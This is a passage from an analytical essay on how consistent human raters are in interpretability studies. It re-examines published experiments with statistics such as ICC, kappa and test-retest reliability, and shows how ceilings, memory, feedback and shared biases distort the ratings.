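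Rating scales can turn balanced errors into biased ones. Suppose a feature deserves a 5 on a scale that stops at 5. Half of the raters give it a 5, a quarter would rate it one point higher, and a quarter rate it one point lower. The raters who would go higher have to enter a 5, so the average is 4.75 however many people take part. If the errors are two points instead of one, the average falls to 4.5. A tired panel could therefore rate clear features as less interpretable than an alert panel would, even if both panels' judgements were unbiased before the scale cut them off. At the bottom of the scale, the same effect raises the average, so noisy ratings make good and bad features look more alike.

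In the casino competition, guesses could not go below zero but had no upper limit, and a few enormous guesses pulled up the ordinary average. It was between 346% and 911% too high, depending on the year. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, was much closer. It was 19% too low in 2013 and 32% too low in 2014, but 86% too high in 2015, despite more than 400,000 guesses that year. Using the geometric mean removed much of the error caused by the skewed guesses, but not the error that people shared.

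If raters understand the question differently, the average mixes answers to different questions. Suppose, as before, that some raters judge whether the example images look alike and others judge whether the feature is easy to name. A feature for an unusual texture gets a 5 from raters who judge likeness and a 2 from those who judge naming. A feature for dogs in many settings gets a 2 from the first group and a 4 from the second. If the panel is evenly split, the texture feature ranks higher, with an average of 3.5 against 3.0. If 70% of the panel judges naming, the dog feature ranks higher, with 3.4 against 2.9. Repeating the study with a similar mix of raters will give the same ranking, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the raters were answering the same question.

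Raters are unlikely to notice the problem. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* examined what people mean by common words for animals and politicians. Participants tended to believe that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer.

### Robust group effects with unreliable individual scores

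Researchers often want to compare two explanation methods instead of scoring individual features. The difference between the methods can be easy to reproduce even when each rater's preference is not. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) found this pattern in well-known psychological tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower when the word names a different colour. In the flanker task, they report which way an arrow points and are slower when the arrows beside it point the other way.

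The Stroop and flanker effects appear in nearly every study. But when two samples of students repeated the tasks three weeks later, the ICC for the size of each person's effect was 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop task, and 0.40 and 0.57 for the flanker task. Students who were slowed more than most in the first session often were not in the second.

The two results are compatible because real differences between people raise the ICC, which here compares people instead of features, but make a group effect harder to detect. The test for a group effect compares the average effect with its standard error, and these differences make the standard error larger. A task that affects everyone about equally is therefore good for demonstrating an effect but poor for ranking people by its size.

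The table applies this to two invented studies. In each study, thirty raters score the features under both explanation methods. A rater's advantage is their average score for method 1 minus their average score for method 2.

| | Raters benefit about equally | Raters benefit very differently |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of method 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of raters' real advantages | 0.2 | 1.0 |
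| Standard deviation of momentary error in each rater's advantage | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Test-retest reliability of raters' advantages | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Standard error of the average advantage | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Average advantage divided by its standard error | 6.1 | 2.5 |

When raters benefit about equally from method 1, the study gives strong evidence that it scores higher on average but can't identify which raters benefit most. If the benefit varies widely between raters, the study can identify those raters well, but the average advantage is less certain. The momentary error is the same in both cases, so low reliability in the first does not mean that raters were careless. A study can also rank features well while ranking raters badly, because this reliability concerns only differences between raters.

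Subtracting one score from another often lowers reliability further. In Hedge and colleagues' first sample, response times in the flanker task had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between them had an ICC of 0.40. Subtraction removes the large, stable differences in people's general speed but leaves the errors in both response times. Similarly, comparing two methods within each rater removes that rater's general strictness, which makes the comparison more precise but leaves less stable variation for distinguishing one rater from another.

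Better tasks can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that decision-conflict tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the conflicting information measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials per task. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know which raters benefit from an explanation method may need a task that brings out differences between raters, not just more answers to the task that showed the average benefit.

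## What interpretability studies have found about rater consistency

Hedge and colleagues had the same students come back after three weeks, so they could compare each student's results across sessions. Borowski and colleagues made a similar comparison within one session of an interpretability experiment. Other researchers asked people for the same rating before and after a task, or collected each answer once and compared different people's answers. These other studies give weaker evidence about self-consistency, but some still put limits on it.

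### Repeated trials in a prediction task

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people who knew the type of network under study predicted which of two photographs strongly activates a feature map. Each person judged 45 feature maps in three conditions: with synthetic example images, with natural example photographs, and with no examples. They rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3. They got 178 of the 180 catch trials right, so inattention probably explains little of any inconsistency.

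At the end, each participant repeated six trials from each condition, which gave 60 pairs of answers per condition. Borowski and colleagues plotted how often participants chose the same photograph again. They describe consistency as high with synthetic and natural examples, and as moderate without examples.

The earlier formula, p² + (1 − p)², gives how often participants with accuracy p would match their own answers if they decided afresh each time. The table compares this benchmark with two other cases, one where participants remember being told the correct answer and always give it on the repeat, and one where they have a settled answer to every trial. Accuracy without examples was close to chance, so the table uses 50% for it.

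| Example images | Accuracy | Self-agreement if participants decide afresh | Self-agreement if they remember the correct answer | Self-agreement if every answer is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 70% | 82% | 100% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Participants were more accurate with examples than without, and this could explain why they were also more consistent. They would agree with themselves more often with examples whether they decided afresh each time or remembered the correct answers. The higher consistency is therefore no evidence that they had settled views about the feature maps.

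Sixty pairs are also too few for a precise comparison with the benchmark. The standard error is about 6 percentage points when true agreement is 70%, and about 5 points when it is 85%. Chance could plausibly explain a score above the benchmark unless self-agreement exceeded roughly 82% with synthetic examples, or 94% with natural ones. The margins are probably wider than this, because the 60 pairs came from only ten people.

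The benchmark is also a minimum, because it assumes that all feature maps were equally hard, which they were not. On one feature map, only four of the ten participants were right with natural examples, although nine were right with synthetic ones. If every participant had a 92% chance of being right on every feature map, four or fewer would be right on at least one of the 45 maps in only about one experiment in 500.

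### Selection, memory and feedback

Borowski and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the repeated trials. In describing their method, they say they chose six at random from each condition, but in their results they say they took the three trials with the highest confidence and the three with the lowest. Both accounts could be partly true, because with only three levels of confidence and 45 trials per condition, many trials must have tied, and the researchers may have chosen at random among them.

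The difference affects the benchmark. Suppose a participant is always right on the three confident trials and has a 64% chance of being right on each of the three doubtful ones. Average accuracy is still 82%, but expected self-agreement is 77%, compared with 70% if the chance of being right were 82% on every trial. This happens even though the participant decides afresh each time. If the researchers chose trials by confidence, accuracy on those trials may also differ from accuracy in the whole condition, which would make the benchmarks in the table wrong.

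Feedback is a more serious problem. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, and many said afterwards that they remembered the repeated trials. This seems to have helped them most in the condition without examples, where accuracy rose most and they had little except memory to go on. Some of those trials may also have been fresh in their minds, because trials without examples came before and after the main blocks with examples.

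Accuracy rose slightly with natural examples and fell slightly with synthetic ones. If participants had remembered the correct answer to half of the synthetic trials and performed as before on the rest, their accuracy should have risen from 82% to about 91%. The small fall suggests that many participants recognised the images without remembering which one was correct. This interpretation is tentative because there were only 60 pairs, and tiredness could have hidden some benefit from memory. A few participants said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

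Participants may also have changed their answers because they had learned something. Most reported adapting their strategy during the experiment. Someone who begins by matching colours and later learns to match shapes may correct an early mistake on the repeat, which lowers self-agreement even though the change isn't momentary noise.

A count of repeated mistakes would be more informative than overall self-agreement. At 82% accuracy, about 11 of the 60 first answers with synthetic examples should be wrong. Participants would repeat about two of those mistakes if they decided afresh, none if they remembered the feedback, and all 11 if they held firm but wrong theories. This small sample would be enough to distinguish firm theories from the other two explanations. Borowski and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could count the repeated mistakes.

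### Ratings before and after a task

In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants, both experts and lay people, rated the same three feature maps at the start of the experiment and again at the end. For each map, they saw synthetic images beside natural photographs that strongly activated it. They used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs. The three maps came from a published selection of especially interpretable ones, so high ratings would be expected.

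The average ratings were close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. Some people found the images intuitive while others found them unhelpful, so the neutral average does not mean that most people had a neutral opinion.

The averages also rose only slightly overall between the two occasions, and the increase was statistically significant for only one of the three feature maps. But individual changes can cancel out in an average, as they would if 11 people had moved up by 60 points and 11 had moved down by 60.

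The significant result implies that most people came to find the images for that feature map more intuitive, rather than changing their ratings at random. Borowski and colleagues used a signed-rank test, which ranks each person's change by size and takes its direction into account. With 23 people, the reported p-value below 0.001 is possible only if about two-thirds or more changed in the same direction.

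The likely cause is the 160 main trials of the prediction task that participants completed between the two ratings. They received feedback after each trial, and half of the trials used synthetic images. By the second rating, participants had far more experience of such images and had seen how often they led to correct predictions, so this is not a pure retest. A changed rating could come from practice, from a different use of the slider or from momentary noise, and two ratings per person can't separate these. A control group that spent the same time on an unrelated task would have helped.

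In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online for 19 short studies of methods that explain an image classifier's decisions, such as heatmaps that highlight important parts of a photograph. Participants answered a similar question about their own understanding of the method three times: after reading about it, after using it in a task, and after learning how well they had done. Their average ratings were 3.7, 3.8 and 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good".

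These averages are precise because many people took part, but they are little evidence of whether each person was consistent. The first two sets of ratings both had a standard deviation of 0.9. With the same averages of 3.7 and 3.8, individual ratings would typically have changed by about 0.4 points if the correlation between the two sets was 0.9, or by about 1.1 points if it was 0.2.

The fall from 3.8 to 3.5 was statistically significant, but it is not a sign of unreliable raters. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Someone who thinks they understand a method and then learns that they did badly has a good reason to lower their rating. The first two ratings are closer to a retest, because participants saw no score between them. However, participants had practised with the method before the second rating, and the studies lasted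 only about 7 to 14 minutes on average, so many people could probably remember their first rating.

### What a single answer per rater can show

A study that collects each answer once can still give a minimum for self-consistency. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of choosing the left-hand photograph on some trial, and Ben has a 40% chance. If they saw the trial twice and decided independently each time, Ana would match herself 82% of the time and Ben 52%, an average of 67%. They would match each other only 42% of the time. For any two raters, with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

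average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so on average people should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others. The same holds for ratings on a scale, because one person's two ratings also share that person's lasting tendencies. High agreement between raters therefore implies good self-consistency, provided people's standards don't change. When agreement between raters is low, self-consistency could be anywhere from equally low to perfect.

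### Agreement in a second prediction task

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up experiment with forced choices. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a different part hidden by a plain square in the average colour of the area it covered. Participants were asked which copy activated the unit more. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. Depending on the condition, they first saw synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, partly blurred photographs or no examples.

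Unlike the earlier experiment, this one gave feedback only during practice, so it would have suited repeated items better. But each online participant answered 18 main trials, and the researchers compared their answers with other people's. Within a condition, five people saw each set of photographs, so pairs of participants could be compared on identical trials.

Cohen's kappa was at most 0.40, both among participants and between participants and simple rules for choosing a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that agreement was systematic but fairly low. This agreement can still be higher than accuracy alone would produce. When shown examples, participants were right about 67% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and all trials were equally hard, two participants would agree on 56% of trials, and kappa would be 0.12.

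A kappa of 0.40 corresponds to agreement on about 70% of trials. Two people who are each right on 67% of trials and agree on 70% must both be right on 52% and both be wrong on 18%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on only 11%. Pairs near the top of the reported range must therefore have made many of the same mistakes.

One of the simple rules Zimmermann and colleagues tested used a program that predicts where people look in a photograph, and always chose the copy whose square hid the less eye-catching part. This rule agreed with participants' choices better than any other they tested. People who are unsure what a unit responds to may choose the copy that keeps the most noticeable part of the photograph visible. If they do this every time, they will repeat both their correct answers and their mistakes, so good self-consistency would not show that they had understood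 the unit.

Two of the researchers also saw the same photographs several times during the experiment. They first labelled the photographs for another part of the study, then completed every set in all five conditions, with different examples beside the photographs. These are not exact repeats if an item includes everything on the screen, and a changed answer might be a sensible response to better examples. The published data could still show how often each researcher switched answers. A low rate would suggest that they relied mainly on the photographs themselves or remembered their earlier choices.

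To produce the labels, three of the researchers separately judged which square covered more of the main object in each photograph. This question is more concrete than whether a unit is interpretable, and the judges had designed the experiment, but 58 of the 180 trials still had no clear answer. In 36 of these, at least two researchers gave the lowest confidence rating. In the other 22, one researcher had low confidence and the other two disagreed. Many photographs contained several prominent objects, so part of the inconsistency came from the photographs and would have remained with more careful judges.

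### Six judges and all five ratings

People can disagree even more when they rate an explanation instead of making a prediction. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) describes a pilot study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which six judges assessed explanations from systems that decide whether one piece of text follows from another. Acting as the intended users, the judges rated how comprehensible each explanation was on a five-point scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good".

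The intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.4. More than half of the explanations received at least one rating in the bottom two categories and at least one in the top two. For 32 explanations, the six judges used all five categories.

The last two results depend heavily on the number of judges. If judges picked categories at random, two judges would give ratings from opposite ends of the scale to 32% of explanations. Six judges would do so for 91%, and would use all five categories for about 12%. Each extra judge makes a wide spread more likely, even if individual judges are no less reliable, so the ICC is a better basis for comparison with other studies.

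An ICC of 0.4 is worse if it describes the average of all six judges than if it describes a single judge. If it describes a single judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for the average of six, so the averages could rank the explanations fairly well. If it describes the average, a single rating has a reliability of only 0.10, and even the averages could not rank the explanations well.

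Neither figure shows whether the judges would have repeated their own ratings. One judge may consistently prefer short explanations while another wants every step spelled out, or "comprehensible" may have been so vague that each judge's answers varied from day to day. Voorhees concludes that there are no general answers to what explanations should contain or how to present them. That conclusion is more convincing if the judges had stable but different needs. If they were mostly unsure how to use the scale, a clearer question might have produced much more agreement.

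### Does expertise explain the disagreement?

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found even lower agreement and offered an explanation. They built a system that stores statistics about the parts of a network and uses a language model to answer questions about them, such as what a part encodes. They tested it on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses pictures of faces into a set of numbers and reconstructs the pictures, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which sorts small photographs into ten classes.

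Nine people evaluated the system's answers for each network, giving 315 evaluations for the VAE and 297 for the CNN. In each evaluation they rated seven qualities from 1 to 5, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. The average rating was 4.01 for the VAE and 4.05 for the CNN. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement averaged 0.066 for a single rating and 0.377 for the mean of all nine on the VAE, and 0.060 and 0.353 on the CNN.

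Chouman and colleagues argue that these low values come from systematic differences between experts and beginners rather than random disagreement. Experts did give lower ratings, with an overall average of 3.76 for the VAE, compared with 4.11 for people with intermediate knowledge and 4.17 for beginners. For the CNN, the averages were 3.75, 4.00 and 4.40. Differences in strictness do lower an ICC for absolute agreement, so the argument is right about the direction of the effect. We can also estimate its size from the published figures.

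First, we need the total amount of disagreement about the same answer. For the VAE, two raters gave identical ratings 32.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. They therefore differed by exactly one point in 46.3% of comparisons and by two or more in 21.6%. If we count every larger difference as exactly two points, the average squared difference is

0.463 × 1² + 0.216 × 2² = 1.33

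The difference between two ratings includes the variation in both, so the variance of a single rating around the average for that answer is half the variance of the difference, or 0.66. The true figure is higher if some raters differed by three or four points.

The variance due to expertise, measured as the variance of the three groups' average ratings, is about 0.04 for the VAE when averaged over the seven qualities. This assumes the groups are the same size. The table gives the results for both networks.

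| | VAE | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between ratings of the same answer, at least | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Part due to differences between expertise groups | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Share of disagreement due to expertise, at most | 6% | 11% |
| ICC for one rating, as published | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC for one rating with group differences removed | 0.070 | 0.067 |

Expertise can explain why experts' average ratings are lower, but not why agreement is so poor. At least 89% of the disagreement has some other source, so removing the expertise effect barely changes the reliability of a rating. Some of this other disagreement may come from differences in strictness between people in the same group, and some from lasting differences of opinion about particular answers. The rest is momentary noise.

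### Near agreement and agreement about rankings

Chouman and colleagues also argue that the raters agreed better than the ICC suggests, because ratings were within one point of each other in 78.4% of comparisons for the VAE and 75.9% for the CNN. They call this strong practical agreement. But most ratings were near 4, so many would be this close by chance.

Raters would sometimes agree even if they ignored the answers and picked ratings at random. If they chose 5 in 30% of cases, 4 in 45%, 3 in 20% and 2 in 5%, their ratings would have an average of 4.0 and a variance of 0.70, close to the values for the real ratings. Two such raters would give identical ratings 33.5% of the time and ratings within one point of each other 80.5% of the time, and the real raters agreed no more often than that.

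Chouman and colleagues' own figures for Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, support the same conclusion. It averaged −0.022 for the VAE and −0.009 for the CNN, so exact agreement was no higher than chance. They recommend that future studies report rates of near agreement alongside the usual reliability statistics. Those rates are useful only if readers also know how much near agreement to expect by chance.

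The other reason is that raters supposedly agreed about relative quality even when they used the scale differently. The evidence is Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same things, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.260 for the VAE and 0.083 for the CNN. With m raters, the average rank correlation between two of them is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For nine raters, this gives 0.17 for the VAE (weak agreement) and −0.03 for the CNN (no agreement).

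These rankings are also of the seven qualities, not of the system's answers. They show, for example, whether raters gave higher marks for coherence than for usefulness, so even perfect agreement would not show that raters agreed on which answers were better. The groups did not all rank the qualities alike either, although Chouman and colleagues claim that every group rated coherence and specificity highest. For the VAE, people with intermediate knowledge gave their highest ratings for correctness and comprehensibility. For the CNN, beginners rated trustworthiness third out of seven, although it is supposed to be among the lowest.

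### Similar answers or inconsistent raters

The ICC may be low largely because the answers were similar in quality. They all came from one system, which used fixed templates to present its statistics, and the automatic checks found that more than 94% of the facts cited were accurate. If the answers were about equally good, even careful raters would produce a low ICC. With an ICC of 0.066 and a within-answer variance of 0.66, the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, compared with about 0.81 points for individual ratings of the same answer.

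The three raters in the study by Li and colleagues agreed with each other much more than the people who rated the VAE and CNN answers did, but they probably had an easier task. They had specific criteria, and they judged language model features, which can range from having an obvious topic to having no visible pattern. Their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more careful.

Similar answers would explain a low ICC, but not why ratings of the same answer differ by 0.81 points. To explain that difference, we need to know whether each rater would give the same rating again. Chouman and colleagues describe the experts' standards as "stricter but internally consistent", but nobody in the reliability analysis rated the same answer twice. The experts' ratings were more spread out than those of the other groups, but this could mean either that experts made finer distinctions or that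 they were less consistent.

Repeated ratings could have shown whether the disagreement came mostly from lasting differences between people or from momentary noise. If each of the nine VAE raters had judged four answers a second time, the study would have needed 36 evaluations on top of its 315. The correlation between the two sets of ratings might be 0.7 or more if lasting differences dominated, and close to 0.1 if noise did. With 36 pairs, the standard errors would be about 0.09 and 0.17 respectively, small enough to distinguish the two cases.

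## How consistent people are in comparable judgement tasks

Researchers in other fields have had people judge the same material twice, and their results give a rough idea of how consistent judgements of interpretability are likely to be. The studies use different scales, delays and statistics, so an average across them would be meaningless.

### How rarely researchers report self-consistency

*Consistency is Key*, published in its final form in 2025, includes a review of the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Abercrombie and colleagues found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers report how well people agreed with their own earlier labels. Many of the others involved no human labelling, as the researchers acknowledge, so the share must be higher among papers that could have reported self-consistency.

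More than half of the 56 papers are about machine translation, and most of those collected judgements of translation quality. Fifteen papers give too little information to work out how much time passed before an item was shown again. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, although a few left gaps of up to a year. The papers that explain why items were repeated usually mention quality control or rater consistency. None discusses whether a changed answer might reveal something about the item.

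### A quarter of labels changed within two weeks

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran an experiment with four tasks. In the two social tasks, people decided whether a text is offensive and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In the entailment task, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining".

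For each of the four tasks, the researchers chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. Thirty American crowdworkers started the first task, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Options | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people | Kappa for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.17 |
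| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.23 |

People changed 25.8% of their answers on average, and a few careless workers can't explain this. The most consistent person changed 18.5% of answers and the least consistent changed 32.5%. The standard deviation across people was 4.3 percentage points, and with 200 repeats per person, chance alone would produce about 3.

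The choice of contested items probably lowered these percentages, but the 16 people who finished may have been more careful than the 14 who did not, which would have raised them. In the same research group's earlier study of hate speech, run on the same platform over a similar period, people repeated 74.5% of their labels.

The kappas look much worse than the percentages because the researchers averaged them over items. For a single text, kappa is high only if the people who call it offensive in the first round are the same people who call it offensive in the second. The chance level is then roughly how often two different people agree, and the overall figures give

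(0.742 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.23

which matches the reported average. This also gives a rough estimate of where the disagreement came from. Two different people gave different answers 33.3% of the time, and one person on two occasions did so 25.8% of the time. Lasting personal differences therefore account for only 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points, or 23% of the disagreement. The crowdworkers resembled the invented Panel B, where the share was 28%. Some of the remaining 77% may be real changes of opinion over the two weeks, while any answers that people remembered would make the lasting share look too large.

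### Ambiguous items and subjective items

This experiment did not support the idea that people change their answers more often on ambiguous items than on subjective ones. Two researchers had labelled the items subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and agreement and self-consistency did not differ significantly between these groups (p = 0.26).

This is only weak evidence that ambiguity doesn't matter, because the two researchers often disagreed about which items were ambiguous. Their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They settled disagreements by discussing them with a third author, but labels this unreliable could easily hide a real relationship. Each item's consistency is also uncertain, because it is estimated from 16 pairs of answers and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

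The results did not support another of the researchers' expectations, that the social tasks would be more subjective than the linguistic ones. Entailment, which people often treat as objective, had the largest gap between self-agreement and agreement with others. Lasting differences between people account for about 34% of the disagreement in that task, compared with 15% to 19% in the other three. People may have had firm but different ideas of how strictly one sentence must follow from another. This difference between tasks is tentative because the study had only 16 people, but it is a reason not to assume that a factual-sounding question about a feature will get stable answers.

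### Professional judgements and the length of the gap

Ashton (2000) reviewed experiments in which professionals judged the same material twice, in tasks that resembled their everyday work. Most of the experiments were in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, or business. Average reliability differed between fields, and between repeats within one session and repeats a few days to several months later. The experiments varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

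*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which examines how well people's judgements match real outcomes, cites Ashton's review, in which mean test-retest reliability was 0.78 across professional fields and 0.73 in medicine. If a person's ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, a reliability of 0.78 implies a within-rater standard deviation of √(1 − 0.78) = 0.47 points. That is close to the 0.5 points of the rater in the ten-feature example, who changed half of the ratings, so a reliability of 0.78 does not mean that professionals repeated 78% of their judgements.

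Two studies cited in *Consistency is Key* tested how the delay between repeated judgements affects self-consistency. Xuansong Li and colleagues (2010) had people match the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and found that their self-consistency fell steadily as the delay grew from one week to two weeks to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that people's ratings on a scale also changed more as the delay grew from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or changing standards would produce this pattern.

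Qiu and colleagues' study of chatbot answers shows how consistent people can be when the gap between ratings is much shorter. Eight annotators rated how alike two answers were overall and, a day later, how alike they were in meaning and in form. Each annotator gave three ratings for each question, with the sides reversed, for a total of 24 ratings per question. The last column of the table compares different people's ratings of the same pair.

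| Similarity rated from 1 to 5 | Same rating on the repeat | Average change in points | Within-rater standard deviation | Two people within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 78.1% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 84.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 81.5% |

No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point. If people had differed from their own first ratings as much as they differed from other people's, this would have happened less than 2% of the time on each question, so they were more consistent with themselves than with one another. The study has too few repeats to show which question gets the most consistent answers, because a match rate of 18 out of 24 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

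Memory may have made the repeated ratings more consistent. The task took about an hour, so the shortest gaps between repeats were probably around ten minutes. By the time annotators repeated their ratings of meaning and form, they had probably seen the same pair three times. Ratings of the SALAMI duplicates, which participants may also have seen within minutes of each other, changed by a similar amount, 0.47 points on average.

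### Finding a pattern and naming it

People may recognise the same pattern twice but name it differently each time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) tested this with English translations of three Sumerian myths. Shvets, the study's only human reader, divided each myth into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as preparation, disruption or return. Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

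| Myth | Kappa for boundaries | Kappa for functions |
|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The functions changed more than the boundaries in every myth, even though Shvets had invented the seven categories and knew them well. In many cases, the same function started earlier or later in the text. In Inanna's Descent, two readings started the same function at the same place 8 times, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and one stretch of text apart 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs to be tested on new readings.

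These shifts make the labels look less consistent than they were. The kappa for functions compares the text line by line, so if a function starts 20 lines earlier in the second reading, all 20 lines count as changed. The two kappas are also hard to compare because one is based on two categories, one of which is rare, and the other is based on seven.

Shvets argues that the long gaps can't explain the difference in consistency between boundaries and functions, because both come from the same readings. But a long gap could affect functions more. For example, a reader might be able to see where to divide the text each time, but choose functions based on an interpretation they have since forgotten. The retest Shvets proposes, after a short interval, would help to settle this. The results may also differ for other readers.

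Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, found that people apply some labels much more consistently than others. Twenty-five people read dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques each dialogue contained. When they labelled the same dialogues again two to four weeks later, they kept an average of 65% of the labels for each technique. They kept 75% of the labels for "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes a large request and then a smaller one, but only 41% of those for "liking". When they replaced one label with another, the most common change was from "liking" to "labeling".

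Descriptions of features could change in the same way. A rater might notice the same part of the example images each time, but write "fur" on one occasion and "animal legs" on another. Asking the rater to also mark the relevant part of each image would show whether they had noticed a different part or described the same part differently.

### Changes that may come from learning

Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether people get better at labelling with practice. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the first 30 again. The 25 people included psychologists and communication experts, whom the researchers classed as experts, and teachers, parents and adolescents, classed as non-experts.

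A person could choose several techniques for one dialogue, so exact agreement would be too strict. The researchers compared the two sets of labels by dividing the number of techniques in both sets by the number in either. Someone who first chose flattery and liking, and later flattery and labeling, would score 1/3. They then corrected for chance with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

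| | Experts | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the same person, first and last rounds | 0.514 | 0.394 | 0.442 |
| Alpha between people, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 | 0.319 |
| Alpha between people, last round | 0.405 | 0.286 | 0.327 |

Several results suggest that people learned something. They took less time per dialogue in the last round (5.9 minutes instead of 6.6), and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Their written comments became more detailed, and the experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28.

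It is less clear that they got better at identifying the techniques. If everyone had moved towards the same correct standard, agreement between people should have risen noticeably, but the overall increase of 0.008 was not statistically significant. People can also become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

The researchers also used the labels to teach language models to identify the techniques, then compared the models' labels with people's labels for the other dialogues. With 30 examples, the average match rose from 0.521 with first-round labels to 0.536 with last-round labels. However, a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings took place straight after the first round, so the last-round labels may have matched the test labels better simply because people produced both after it.

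A third round would help separate learning from noise. If people had settled on a new standard, their second and third answers should match better than their first and second. If the changes were only momentary noise, every pair of rounds should match about equally well.

### Which tasks resemble interpretability judgements

The table compares the tasks by their scale, the delay between answers and how subjective they are. The figures in the last column use different measures, so they can't be ranked.

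| Task | Possible answers | Delay | Is there a correct answer? | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language tasks | 2 or 3 labels | Two weeks | Disputed for these items | 69% to 81% of answers repeated |
| Professional judgements | Varied | Same session to several months | Often, from a known outcome | Average reliability of 0.78 |
| Similarity of chatbot answers | 1 to 5 | Same session | No | Average change of 0.21 to 0.33 points |
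| Functions in myths | 7 labels | Five weeks to ten months | No | Kappa of 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Influence techniques | Any of 20 labels | Two to four weeks | No agreed key | Alpha of 0.44 |

The similarity ratings are the closest match for rating a feature's interpretability from 1 to 5, because both require people to turn a general impression into a number with no correct answer to check it against. The results suggest that one-point changes are common even within a session. Ratings of features would probably change more over several weeks.

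Judging the myths and the influence techniques is more like describing a feature in words or choosing a label for it. The wide range between "door-in-the-face" and "liking" suggests that consistency will depend heavily on the feature. A rater may describe a feature for bicycles the same way every time but keep changing their description of one for formal language.

None of the tasks in the table closely matches predicting which photograph activates a feature. The face-matching experiment by Carragher and Hancock, in which people got partly different pairs right each time, is closer because every pair had a correct answer. The average of 0.78 for professionals is probably too high an estimate for interpretability studies that use crowdworkers, who don't have years of practice at judging features.

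The number of possible answers also matters when comparing a new study with these figures. Suppose raters repeat 75% of their answers after two weeks. Kappa is 0.50 if they chose between "interpretable" and "not interpretable" and used both equally often, but 0.69 if they used all five points of a scale equally often.

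## Errors that neither repetition nor averaging removes

Raters can answer repeated items consistently and agree with one another, yet all be wrong in the same way. To detect this shared bias, a researcher has to compare their ratings with another kind of evidence.

### How a shared bias affects scores

Suppose researchers want to know how well people could predict what activates a feature, but they collect ratings of interpretability from 1 to 5 instead. By that standard, one feature deserves a 3.0. Its example images happen to be attractive, and every rater adds b = 0.5 points because of this. Each rating is then

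rating = deserved score + b + the rater's own error

When a rater scores the feature again, both ratings contain b, so it drops out of their difference. When many raters score the feature, their individual errors cancel if those errors are independent and balanced, but b remains, so the average settles at 3.5 instead of 3.0.

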